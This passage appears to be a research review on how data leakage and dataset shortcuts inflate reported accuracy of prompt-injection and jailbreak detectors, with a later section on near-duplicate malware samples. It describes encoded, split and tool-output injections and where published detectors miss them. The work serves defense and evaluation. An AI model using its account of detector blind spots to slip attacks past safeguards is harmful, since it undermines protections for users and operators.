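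A difference in training data may explain this pattern. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets, along with injections the company wrote using research papers, security competitions and suggestions from users. Sources this broad may well have included encoded and split attacks, but outsiders can't fully check. When a user called timesler asked for more information in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a Protect AI representative replied that the company balances transparency against confidentiality.

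If the training data did include such attacks, the 93.6% doesn't show that the detector generalises to new types, because the attacks Akhi withheld from the other detector were not new to this one.

The Protect AI detector had a perfect score on obfuscated attacks, but among the additional 200 prompts it also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded ones, so it too seems to respond largely to the encoding. It did much better on split prompts, catching every attack and correctly passing 88% of the harmless ones. Broad training data may have helped it distinguish attacks from harmless prompts when they were split, but not when they were encoded.

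The detector's results also vary with the source of the prompts. Protect AI reports an accuracy of 99.93% on its evaluation dataset and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't used for training, so the error rate is almost 70 times as high on the second set. On a public collection of prompts written by people, Akhi found that the detector caught 36.7% of 60 injections. Akhi's own detector caught 22.2%.

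Another published detector, from the company deepset, caught 98.3% of these injections after training on a different part of the same collection. It did much worse on Akhi's test, where it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

Synthetic prompts may also be easier to classify than real ones. Shire and Kim's ordinary test set contains both attacks and harmless prompts. A language model generated some of them from templates or examples, and the rest are based on outside collections. Their best detector had an F1 of 99.7% on the generated prompts and 98.3% on the others, which is 0.3 points short of a perfect score on the first group and 1.7 points short on the second. The detector had trained on both kinds of prompt, so this difference appears even when no attack type is withheld from training.

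### Can developers add new attacks as they appear?

Akhi's 24 examples suggest that a developer might not need to anticipate every attack if she can collect a few examples of each new one soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had already tested this idea on jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update their defences quickly.

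Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six published jailbreak strategies. The defence first receives one or more successful examples of each strategy. A language model then makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to write imitations that use the same approach for different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material. Fine-tuning an existing detector on the examples and imitations, together with an equal number of harmless chat messages, worked best.

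With just one observed example per strategy, the updated detector reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% on average across the language models it protected. These attacks came from the original attack methods but used harmful requests that weren't in the training examples. On altered variants of the strategies, the success rate fell by 93.6%.

Both reductions are large, but they leave 0.4% and 6.4% of the attacks' original success rates, so the altered attacks kept about sixteen times as large a share of their success. The actual success rates may differ by more or less than a factor of sixteen, because each percentage is relative to the starting rate for its own set of attacks.

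When the researchers trained the detector only on repeated copies of the observed examples, the two kinds of attack had an average success rate of 12%. With the full set of imitations, the average was about 1.3%. Generated variants can therefore be very useful for training a detector, even when they would be poor evidence of its robustness.

Peng and colleagues call the altered variants "out-of-distribution", a term for data that differs from what a model trained on. But each variant modifies one of the six strategies, and the defence had seen an example of every strategy before the test. The 93.6% reduction therefore measures how well the defence copes when attackers change a known jailbreak to get around an update. That test is realistic, but it doesn't show what happens when attackers invent a seventh strategy. The update can't begin until someone notices the new strategy and collects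 an example. The benchmark assumes that developers can identify successful jailbreaks by reviewing the model's answers afterwards.

Peng and colleagues also point out that an update the next day would come too late if a single answer could enable serious damage. Rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many answers over a long period.

The false alarm test has the same gap as Akhi's main test. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, but the harmless training examples also came from WildChat. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have adapted the detector specifically to this collection. One of the six strategies uses encoded text, so the detector could raise more false alarms on harmless encoded messages, but ordinary conversations probably contain too few of these to reveal the increase.

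Later work has built on rapid response. Sharma and colleagues name it as one of the additional defences that developers may need alongside their own classifiers. Yang and colleagues tried to automate the step of noticing new attacks. Their detector, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far a prompt lies from its training data in the model's internal representation, labels distant prompts as unfamiliar, and uses them for small updates.

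In a test on ten jailbreak methods, the AdaptiveGuard detector identified 95.5% of the attacks as unfamiliar. The researchers then updated it on one prompt at a time and measured its recall on 50 other attacks made by the same method. It reached its best recall after a median of two updates, though the slowest case took 38. When they updated a single detector on all ten methods in turn, it caught every test attack from each method after being updated on that method.

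This is quick, but the test attacks came from the same ten methods as the updates, so the result shows how fast the detector learns a method it has just encountered. Some of the methods may also have been less new than they seemed, because Yang and colleagues taught AdaptiveGuard what unfamiliar prompts look like with 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, which may include attacks similar to those from the ten methods.

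The AdaptiveGuard paper tested for side effects on 954 prompts in ordinary language, 314 of them harmless, and performance on these prompts barely changed during the updates. The test didn't include harmless prompts in unusual forms, which are most at risk because AdaptiveGuard could flag them as unfamiliar and then learn from them as if they were attacks. This problem couldn't arise in the experiment because every prompt used for an update really was an attack.

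### Unfamiliar to which model?

Sharma and colleagues found that one of their two classifiers did better on supposedly unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the language model's answer as it appears. A language model wrote much of the training data for both, following a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

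To test the system, the researchers collected jailbreak attempts aimed at ten forbidden questions. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text transformations missing from the training data. The language model protected by classifiers blocked over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* compared classifiers of different sizes. The input classifiers did worse on the held-out attacks than on the others, as one would expect, but the output classifiers did better. An appendix gives two explanations. The researchers chose the held-out attacks for unfamiliar changes to the user's messages, but an output classifier reads only the answers, and an unusual request can still produce a harmful answer much like those in the training data. Many of the held-out jailbreaks also seemed to make the language model's answers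 worse, and the researchers suspect that these strange answers were easier to recognise as harmful.

The same set of attacks was therefore out-of-distribution for the input classifier but not necessarily for the output classifier. Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the training data of the model being tested. Akhi's detector was not trained on Akhi's obfuscated prompts, but Protect AI's detector may have been trained on similar ones.

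A developer who uses a published held-out split should therefore compare it with her own training data before treating the score as evidence about new attacks. If she is buying a detector and the seller keeps the training data confidential, she can't make that comparison, so she would need to test the detector on attacks that first appeared after the seller finished training it, or on new ones she writes herself.

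## Do prompt-attack detectors recognise the attack or the dataset it came from?

The people who compile a public dataset choose its topics and layout, and often the language model that writes the prompts, so the prompts tend to have more in common than the type of attack. A detector trained on several datasets could learn these other similarities and judge a prompt by the dataset it seems to come from. Withholding an attack type can't reveal this if the same people compiled the withheld attacks and the training data. Fomin tested for it by withholding entire datasets.

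### How leave-one-dataset-out testing works

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts range from office emails to general-knowledge questions.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Fomin's main experiment uses the 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes only these weights.

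Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, then goes as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.
5. Report the result for each dataset, and pool all the scores for an overall figure.

Fomin merged one very small dataset into a larger one built around the same password game, which left 17 evaluation rounds. For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where each probe is trained on examples from every dataset.

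The probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. Given one harmless prompt and one attack, it scored the harmless prompt higher 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO. Across four models from three families, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. All four had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99, so cross-validation did not show which would do worst on a new dataset.

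Some of the drop may come from pooling, which compares scores across probes. The 17 probes train on different data, so a score of 0.3 from one might mean the same as 0.6 from another. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because AUCs within single datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts also ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

### Which datasets have the largest gap?

Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which allows a comparison for each one.

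| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The first accuracy column uses the official test split, and the second uses Fomin's own sample of the dataset. For Mosscap, the test split has 27,728 prompts and Fomin's sample has 10,114. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but the different samples are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

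About half the prompts in the jayavibhav collection are attacks, so guessing would give about 50% and the probe's 69.1% is poor. On SafeGuard, the probe's accuracy barely dropped. It may have learned something general about those attacks, or another dataset may contain very similar ones. The gap was also small on deepset, but the probe was a mediocre detector there, getting about a fifth of the prompts wrong either way.

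Results also varied unpredictably with the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, detected none.

### Datasets with only one label

After the merger, six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore classify prompts from these 11 datasets correctly by identifying the dataset, regardless of what the prompt asks for.

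The Enron dataset is a collection of company emails, all labelled harmless. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of the test emails, but a probe that had never seen the dataset flagged 17.4%. Without Enron, most emails in the training data were probably attacks, because one of the other email sources is entirely malicious and another is 95% malicious. The second probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks. If so, leaving Enron out caused part of the error that LODO measured, but a developer whose training data lacked ordinary emails would have the same problem.

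Single-label datasets explain only part of the gap. Fomin also analysed the datasets with both labels separately, leaving out BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are attacks. On the remaining five, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation. A dataset with both labels can also contain shortcuts, for example if its compiler took the attacks from one source and the harmless prompts from another.

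### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing and about 14% for always choosing the largest dataset.

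Other kinds of data can also reveal which dataset they came from. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish between collections of chatbot conversations with accuracy well above chance, even when the chatbot's replies were hidden.

The 96.6% shows that information about the dataset is available to a detector, but not that the detector uses it. Fomin's next measure, coefficient retention, addresses this by checking how much the weight on a feature depends on any one dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight on feature $j$ when the probe trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The retention of the feature is

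$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here is an invented example with three datasets, A, B and C.

| | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

Almost all the evidence for feature 2 came from dataset B. Both features look equally important in the full probe, but the weight on feature 2 nearly disappears without that dataset.

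Fomin classified features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were shortcuts on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For the Llama model, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of the 14 would have passed a simpler check, because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when the probe was trained without the jayavibhav data.

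Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to attacks, though. If only one dataset contains instructions hidden in tool output, a feature that detects them would lose its weight without that dataset, even though it responds to a real attack technique.

### Do the shortcuts cause the gap?

If the shortcut features caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should improve those results. Fomin removed all the shortcuts identified on the Llama model, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

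The experiment also doesn't rule out that the detector relies on dataset identity. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many of the remaining ones may carry the same information as those Fomin removed.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, then trained the probe. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely by dataset, with recall rising by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

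Fomin tried seven remedies in all, most of them standard methods for helping a model generalise to new sources.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy under LODO (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
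| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. Fomin didn't search every setting, so a better-tuned version might do more.

A later change to the input helped somewhat more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify the input, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO on a different collection of 13 datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that this closes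 the gap with cross-validation.

### Withholding whole categories and checking for duplicates

LODO can still leave training data that closely resembles the test data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for instance, are both collections of harmful requests, so when Fomin left out one, the probe still trained on the other. In an appendix, Fomin measures how much this matters by leaving out all the datasets in a category at once.

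| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training the probe on related data from the same category added 26.5 points for harmful requests, but about one point or less for jailbreaks and indirect injections. A shared category label evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will treat two datasets alike. Even with related data in training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

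In another appendix, Fomin reports that 10.5% of prompts were duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Copied attacks therefore can't have raised recall under LODO. Copied harmless prompts may have lowered the measured false positive rate, because a probe could train on a copy of a prompt from the dataset left out. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, if it changed anything. The check covers only copies between datasets, so near-duplicates within a dataset may still have helped the probes in cross-validation.

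### What else can a probe learn from a dataset?

Fomin's experiments don't show what the probes respond to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the prompts. They trained probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so each prompt's dataset determined its label. On Llama-3.1-8B, one such probe was 99.5% accurate on a random test split but detected only 29.0% of the attacks in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

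Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained partly on AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts correctly, so it flagged about four in five as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless questions, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The content was harmless both times, so the probe must have been reacting largely to AdvBench's phrasing.

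This evidence for a shortcut is more direct than Fomin's, but it comes from much narrower training data. A probe trained on 16 datasets should be less likely to rely on the phrasing of any one of them.

### Do other kinds of detector have the same problem?

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a similar loss in classifiers that read the text itself. They combined nine sources of jailbreak data and split them both at random and by source. The source split used four sources for training and validation and the other five for testing. Recall for a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 95.5% with the random split to 27.0% with the source split. Recall for a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, fell from 97.1% to 66.5%.

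The same Gemma model had an F1 of 99.7% on the five test sources after training on the random mix of all nine, so the difficulty of those sources alone doesn't explain the low scores. However, that mix probably included many of the test prompts, so the figure partly reflects memorisation. The source split also changed the type of attack, since several of the test sources consist of plain harmful requests, while much of the training data wraps such requests in jailbreak templates. The drop in recall therefore reflects both the new sources and the new attack type.

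Many of the misses were confident. One word-based classifier scored 72% of the attacks from new sources as clearly harmless, so a developer couldn't have caught them by sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger detector.

Majhi and colleagues report that a third model, Mamba-130M, kept an F1 of 98.1% on the new sources, which they attribute to its grasp of meaning. This is open to doubt because the model's training data may have included the test sources, and because 97% of the test prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 98.5%. The model's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

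*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared published detectors' results with their training data and showed that these detectors can have the same weakness. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent using tools such as a calendar or a bank account. Each figure is for a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless inputs in the same test.

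PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data, so the test was held out by the usual standard. PIGuard's recall was 97.9% with both halves and 95.1% with the test half alone. Its recall fell by about 3 points on new attack texts from the same generator and by 93 points on another benchmark.

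Liu also tested whether training on an attack's text helps a detector catch it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine is a small sample, but it gives no sign that training on an instruction helped PIGuard catch it in a new context.

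The best detector in both agent simulations, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the shop database. Liu found no text from either test in the parts of the detector's training data that contain planted instructions, but the search could find only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases. The detector had trained on similar inputs, with instructions planted in documents and tool output. It caught only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data.

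### When the threshold comes from the wrong dataset

A detector's threshold can depend on a dataset too. *Beyond AUROC* tests MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model.

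Choosing the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but with Llama-2, average recall over twelve sets of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier recall had depended on a higher false positive rate than the developer had intended.

Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 95% and a false positive rate of 10% or less on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average false positive rate any of these detectors could reach was about 23%.

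### One request in 500 wordings

Prompts in a dataset can also share a feature that is hard to notice because they all look different. The MTK tests included 500 prompts from SAA, the jailbreak method whose public prompts share one request and differ mainly in the suffix. A detector that had learned to recognise that request, or to overlook it, would get nearly the same result on every prompt.

SAA-850, the replacement set with 850 different requests, can show whether this had happened. Each request appears in an SAA template with one of the original suffixes, and the researchers also tested the requests without the suffixes. The table shows MTK's recall at the threshold chosen on real users' prompts.

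| Language model | Original set, one request | SAA-850 | SAA-850 without suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

Recall barely changed when the test used 850 requests instead of one, so repeating a single request had not distorted recall. On the two Llama models, the suffix made the difference, because MTK caught nearly all the prompts without it. The AUC was less stable, falling from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna. Testing on the original set alone could not have shown which results would hold for other requests.

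Detection results for the original prompts were also closely correlated. On Llama-2, loosening the threshold enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased recall on these prompts from 11.4% to 100%. The 500 prompts therefore have an effective sample size not far above one.

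## How do related malware samples on both sides of a split inflate scores?

Much like the reading club's developer, malware authors write a program once and release many versions of it, each a new file in the same family. Recompiling the source code with different settings changes the file but not what the program does. Reconfiguring the program might change only the address of the server it reports to. A packer compresses the program and adds a short piece of code, called a stub, that restores the program when the file runs. An obfuscator rewrites the code so that it looks different but behaves the same. On Android, an attacker can also repackage an app with new images or a new signing certificate without changing the code.

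Malware variants take little effort to make, so there are a lot of them. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites two security organisations that each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. A few families can supply most of a dataset. *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined four public collections of Android malware and found that the ten largest families made up over 70% of the samples in each. One of these collections, Drebin, includes 128 apps that share a package name and have identical code files.

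A random split puts members of every large malware family on both sides, as it does with generated prompts. But criminals, not researchers, made the malware variants, so a deployed malware detector will encounter near-copies of known malware.

### Naming a family and detecting malware

Researchers train models on malware for two tasks. In family classification, the model receives a file already known to be malicious and names its family. In detection, it decides whether a file is malicious or harmless.

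A family classifier can only assign families it has learned, so every family in the test set normally has to be in the training set too. The leakage to look for is near-duplicates from the same family on both sides of the split. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) criticises testing only on known families because new ones inevitably appear in practice, and proposes an additional answer for files that belong to no existing family.

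A detector should flag a malicious file whatever its family. Testers can therefore withhold whole families from its training data, as Akhi did with types of prompt injection.

### How to find copies that file hashes miss

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, looked for near-duplicates in ten datasets that represent programs as images. Most of the images are byteplots, which show each byte of a program, a number from 0 to 255, as a grey pixel of matching shade and arrange the pixels in order in rows of a fixed width. Images of programs from the same family often have similar textures, so a classifier can learn to tell families apart. Papers on the standard benchmarks routinely report accuracies of 97% to 99%.

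People who compile malware datasets usually remove duplicates by file hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate and version number both stay in the dataset. If the benchmark makes images from only the code, which is the same in both apps, the model receives the same image twice.

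Larson and Leach compared the images instead. They found exact copies by hashing the pixels. They also gave each image a perceptual hash, a 64-bit string that is similar for images that look similar, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their hashes differed in at most four bits. They then merged matching pairs into groups, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three went in the same group.

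A loose threshold could group unrelated programs, so they checked it on MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware that includes the program files. They measured the distance between files, where a lower number means more similar bytes. The median distance was 1 for pairs whose images had identical perceptual hashes, 4 for pairs whose hashes differed in one to four bits, and 280 for other pairs from the same family.

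The method finds more leakage with a looser threshold. In MaleVis, a benchmark of Windows programs, 38.3% of test images matched a training image when the perceptual hashes had to be identical, and 50.6% did when the hashes could differ by up to four bits, the highest share among the benchmarks.

The choice of hash matters because removing files with equal hashes can still leave copies on both sides of a split. Such files had already been removed from MalNet-Tiny, a benchmark of Android programs, so repeating that step removed nothing. Yet 14.9% of its test images were pixel-identical to a training image, and 36.2% had a copy or near-copy in the training set.

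### How much of the score comes from copies?

Larson and Leach next trained classifiers on seven of the benchmarks, using an ordinary random split and a content-aware split. For the content-aware split, they kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates before dividing the data, so no test image had a near-duplicate in training. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network.

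| Benchmark | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, content-aware split | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | Not measured | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.5 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.4 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.1 |
| Virus-MNIST | Not measured | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.3 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.7 |
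| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.3 |
| Malimg | About 33% | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.5 |

For MalNet-Tiny, MaleVis and Dumpware10, the share of copies is for the benchmark's published split, but accuracy was measured on a random split. The drops on Dumpware10 and Malimg are too small to distinguish from chance. Models classify malware by family in four of the benchmarks, by broader type (such as adware) in MalNet-Tiny, and into ten clusters in Virus-MNIST. In AndroDex, they classify programs as malicious or not.

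The share of test samples with copies in training doesn't reliably predict how much those copies inflate accuracy. About a third of Malimg's test images had a copy or near-copy in training, but accuracy barely changed without the copies because the dataset is so easy to classify. Even a simple classifier given each image as a 32 × 32 thumbnail scored 98.4% on the random split.

Removing copies also changed the makeup of the Malimg test set. Three families had so few distinct images that they disappeared from it, and in one run the largest remaining class grew from 31.7% to 45.9% of the test images. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier would do equally well on fresh variants of all 25 families.

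A benchmark can have leakage even if its scores are low. MOTIF had the lowest accuracy of the seven benchmarks on a random split, but also the largest drop.

### Was the smaller training set to blame?

Keeping one image per group removed 58% of MaleVis. A classifier might then score lower just because it had less training data, even if copies in the test set had never inflated its score.

To check this, Larson and Leach kept the test set from the content-aware split and removed every related image from the rest of the data. They then drew equal-sized training sets in two ways, either taking one image from each group or choosing images at random and including their duplicates. No training image was a near-duplicate of a test image, so any benefit from duplicates had to come from having more examples to learn from.

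Models trained on sets with duplicates were not significantly more accurate than those trained without them at any training-set size. With the full-size sets, they were less accurate on three of the five benchmarks, by 4.7 points on MaleVis and 2.2 on both MalNet-Tiny and MOTIF, because duplicates replaced more varied examples.

The researchers also trained on all the remaining images, which gave them 1.2 to 2.3 times as many as in the content-aware training set but no additional groups. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points on any benchmark. On MalNet-Tiny, it was 69.99% with all the images and 70.58% with one per group. Restoring the discarded duplicates therefore didn't raise accuracy to the random split's 78.73%, which had depended on test images having copies in the training set.

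Another comparison keeps the training set fixed. Larson and Leach took a classifier trained on a random split and compared its accuracy on test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set (leaked images) and those that didn't (clean images). It classified 94.1% to 100% of the leaked images correctly, depending on the benchmark.

Leaked images might come from easier families, so the researchers reweighted the clean images to match the mix of families among the leaked ones. Accuracy was still lower on clean images than on leaked ones, by 20.8 points on MalNet-Tiny and 32.9 points on MOTIF. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because a variant with many copies may also be typical of its family, which would make it easier to recognise even if none of the copies were in the training set.

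The comparisons produce similar estimates, though. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, scores were 22.0 points higher on leaked images than on clean ones, and 36.2% of test images were leaked. Multiplying the two figures suggests that leakage raised the overall score by about 8 points, close to the 8.4 points lost under the content-aware split.

### What happens when the test samples are newer?

MOTIF records when each sample first appeared, so Larson and Leach could also split it by date. They trained on samples that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on 299 samples, from 53 families, that appeared between February 2020 and May 2021. For comparison, they made random splits with the same number of training and test samples from each family, so the later test could not be harder just because it contained more samples from difficult families.

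Average accuracy was 45.37% with the random splits and 20.62% with the temporal split. Only 2.3% of test images in the temporal split had a near-duplicate in training, compared with about 18% in the random splits. The test malware in the temporal split was also newer, so malware authors had had time to alter it.

The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but the earlier results allow an estimate. Scores were about 33 points higher on leaked MOTIF images, and the share of these images was about 16 percentage points lower in the temporal split, which would account for a loss of about 5 points. The content-aware split lowered the MOTIF score by 10.5 points, and even a loss that large would leave more than half of the 25-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop probably came from changes in the malware itself. The estimate is rough because the test was small and used a single cut-off date.

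### Why does the representation matter?

Whether two samples are duplicates depends on what the model receives. Larson and Leach showed this with MOTIF, which also provides feature vectors (lists of numbers that describe each program's properties). Only 0.1% of the feature vectors had an exact copy, compared with 2.2% of the byteplots of the same programs. For near-duplicates, the shares were 2.2% and 19.7%. The methods for finding near-duplicates in numbers and in images aren't strictly comparable, but removing duplicates also had different effects on accuracy. The image classifier's accuracy fell by 10.5 points, while accuracy with the feature vectors didn't fall.

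MOTIF's creators had already removed duplicate programs, so the duplicates must have arisen when Larson and Leach turned the programs into images, called byteplots. They attribute this to headers, packer stubs and padding that look nearly the same in many byteplots. The images also led to lower accuracy. On identical splits, ResNet-50 was 63.6% accurate on the byteplots, while a classifier using the feature vectors was 73.9% accurate.

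Classifiers can also learn a shortcut from the image format. The row width of a byteplot is arbitrary, and changing it moves the pixels without altering the program. Dumpware10 provides images of the same programs at four widths. Classifiers averaged 96.8% when training and test images had the same width and 76.3% when the widths differed. Training on all four widths together removed the problem.

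Zhao and colleagues found more duplicates in Android collections when they compared samples in less detail. They found no repeated app packages within the collections, whose creators generally check file hashes. In RmvDroid, the newest collection, 2.6% of samples had the same code file as another sample. When they compared only the sequence of instructions, at least 30% of samples in every collection had a duplicate. When they compared only the calls an app makes to the Android system, at least 40% did.

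### Why did removing duplicates barely change some Android results?

Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates but concluded that they have little effect on malware detectors. They described each app by features such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code, and trained a standard classifier to separate malware from harmless apps. They then used ten-fold cross-validation to compare results on datasets of equal size with and without duplicates.

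Removing duplicates lowered almost every score, but never by more than about 1.3 points. In the Drebin collection, for example, removing apps with the same code reduced recall from 95.8% to 94.9%. This is evidence against assuming that every dataset with many duplicates badly inflates scores.

The effect was small partly because the cleaned datasets still contained duplicates. Two apps can have different code but the same features, and the classifier receives only the features. In the datasets labelled as having no duplication, 5% to 27% of the feature vectors were duplicates, compared with 17% to 57% in the others. For RmvDroid with repeated code files removed, the share was 15.7% in the cleaned dataset and 17.6% in the other. Datasets this similar were unlikely to give very different scores.

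The detectors may also have been accurate enough without the copies, as on Malimg. Detection only requires labeling a file malicious or benign, and the features may remain informative when the code changes. Larson and Leach's result for MOTIF's feature vectors fits this explanation, although the task on MOTIF was to name malware families.

Zhao and colleagues also tested classifiers on test sets without duplicates. The main classifier did about equally well whether or not its training set contained duplicates, but decision trees, a simpler method, were up to 2.45 points less accurate when trained with duplicates. This agrees with Larson and Leach's finding that duplicates are a poor substitute for varied examples. Duplicates had a larger effect on clustering, in which an algorithm groups malware without being given family names. They improved the grouping in some collections and made it worse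 in others.

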